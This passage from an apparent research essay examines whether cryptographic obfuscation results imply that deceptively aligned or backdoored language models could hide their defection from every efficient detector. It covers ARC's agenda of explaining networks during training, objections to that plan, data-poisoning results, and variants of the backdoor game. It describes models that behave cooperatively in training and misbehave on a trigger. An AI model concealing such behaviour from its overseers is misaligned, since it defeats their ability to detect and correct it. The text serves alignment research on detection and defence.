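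The cooperative answer would also have to be hard to recover from the deceptive model. This condition is demanding because the model has to compute what its trainers want in order to provide it during training, so it may contain all the machinery for producing the cooperative answer. A defender who found this machinery could run it on each new input and compare the result with the model's actual output. The backdoored circuit would have the same weakness if it contained the full key in readable form. Looser obfuscation would have to hide the machinery from a determined search, as iO hides the key.

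Finally, the cooperative answer would have to be hard to predict from outside the model, as the next output of a pseudorandom function is. But an auditor can see that the assistant should not send a client's money to an unknown account. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by the organisation's executive director, considers a later stage at which people with untrustworthy AI advisers could not recognise malicious behaviour even if someone pointed it out. The analogy with the theorem would be closer then, because people could no longer tell from the output whether it was right.

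Ordinary training might hide bad behaviour by accident. If a developer trains a model against a detector, the bad behaviour most likely to survive is behaviour that the detector misses. But the theorem requires the behaviour to be hidden from every efficient algorithm, which is a much stronger condition than being hidden from one detector.

### How readable trained networks are

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Their argument for this research is philosophical and doesn't measure its progress. The circuit theorem also shows that an explanation can exist without being feasible to extract. An obfuscated pseudorandom function has a very short explanation,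 its key, but no efficient algorithm can extract that key from the circuit.

*Returning to ARC* sets a high standard for understanding a network, which is predicting its behaviour by analysing its mechanism instead of running it. Current networks are black boxes by this standard. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can calculate that rate from the weights.

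There has been more progress on random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by an ARC researcher, reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, from its weights. The algorithm calculates statistical properties of each layer from those of the layer before. On average over random choices of the weights, it is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. But training gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and according to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such structure.

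This is evidence that trained networks are hard to read with present methods. It does not show that they are obfuscated in a sense close to the theorem's, because a better, undiscovered method could exist. A narrower test could also catch one kind of defection even if nobody can explain the whole network.

### The training record as evidence

A developer who trains a model has the training data as well as the finished weights, and can save the model at every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues compare this extra information to the unpunctured key in their proof, which would let a defender detect the trigger at once. Hilton advised studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when something like a backdoor appears.

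ARC's overview makes this central to the organisation's plans, and cites iO as the reason why analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The overview overstates what iO guarantees, describing an obfuscated program as revealing nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible for circuits in general. The argument doesn't need that stronger guarantee, because the circuit theorem uses iO as properly defined and still rules out every efficient inspection.

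ARC's plan is to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the network, use the record to improve an estimate of how often the model will behave catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate. Suppose a model learns that a chemical would make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. An overseer who doesn't know about the ozone damage might approve the model's proposal to use the chemical. If the overseer's estimator incorporates each fact when the model learns it, the estimate should reflect the danger. According to the overview, extracting all such facts from the finished model would probably be infeasible for cryptographic reasons, but extracting them during training seems likely to be possible.

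The comparison with the key is limited because the key is short and gives the correct answer directly, while a training record is enormous and nobody knows how to calculate from it the answer a cooperative model would have given. A copy of the model saved before it became deceptive might serve as a trusted original. But it would probably be less capable than the final model, and the developer would have to know when the deception began.

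A complete record of how a network was made may also explain very little. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to recreate AlphaZero, a game-playing network, but they don't show how it chooses a move. The overview's guess is that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that produce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run.

### Objections from a former colleague

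ARC recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), Matolcsi asks which facts an explanation may assume. No analysis of a network could derive the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because it is a fact about the world, so an explanation has to assume it. But if an explanation can also assume that the model always behaves well when asked to, it can miss deception.

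In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the plan had since changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens within a computation while assuming only facts about the model's input data, preferably simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn a single explanation of about the same size during training.

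The discussion also raises a doubt about how to find such an explanation. Training seems to favour simple models that fit the data, which doesn't necessarily exclude scheming. A similar search for explanations has to account for scheming reliably, even when the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance in training. According to the reply, the explanation should cover all of the model's learned structure, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviour matters. This would answer the objection if such explanations can be found, but the reply acknowledges that finding them is a much more ambitious task.

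In *Returning to ARC*, ARC estimates that good explanations of networks very likely exist, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them is tractable. It gives itself about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, ARC thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

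The overview offers less hope for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but came about for the wrong reasons. This is the part of the agenda closest to the backdoor game. Nobody has yet formulated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explanations.

### Changing the game

In 2024 ARC proposed four changes that might bring the game closer to deceptive alignment:

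- The original function must come from learning on a dataset.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but the trigger must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see the attacker's computation.

Researchers have made the most progress on the version with a dataset. If the attacker may also corrupt part of the data, the problem becomes data poisoning, which Hanneke and colleagues had already studied. In a related result, Kaneko showed in 2026 that an attacker who works only through the labels cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. This result also covers the poisoning of preference data, the records of people's choices between answers that developers use to train models.

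Kaneko's argument does not carry over easily to deceptive alignment. It assumes that the model learns from the labels when to misbehave, but in the bookkeeping example every label is honest. Rerunning the training helps Kaneko's defender, who knows what the malicious output looks like. Someone who reran the assistant's training might get another deceptive model, and would still need to recognise both a real account and a theft.

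*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* instead lets the attacker choose the input. Its results follow a similar pattern to those of Christiano and colleagues. Every task of bounded VC dimension has a defence, but a cryptographic attack rules out defence for some tasks. However, nobody in its game plants a backdoor by choosing f*, so the paper does not settle any of ARC's four versions.

No one seems to have published an analysis of the other three versions by October 2026, but the proof for circuits already suggests something about each.

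Limiting the attacker to polynomial time would not help the defender, because the attack already runs in polynomial time and works for random keys. The defender would still lose with much more time than the attacker, as long as that time was polynomial. A limit would help only if it stopped the attacker from running an obfuscator.

The condition on the trigger must take a lot of computation to check, or the defender could check every input for it. But if the defender can't check it at all, triggers may look just like ordinary inputs, and the attacker regains much of the advantage that the random draw was meant to remove. An interesting version would need a condition between these extremes, or some way for the defender to learn about the condition from the function itself.

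The version in which the defender sees the attacker's computation is the closest to watching a model train, and it needs the most careful definition. If the record includes the original function, the game is trivial because the defender can run that function. Real training has no such original, because it does not start with a finished cooperative model and then corrupt it. A more faithful game would produce the cooperative and deceptive models by similar training processes, then give the defender one of them with its training record. The defender would have to use the record to tell which model it had, without a correct answer to compare against.
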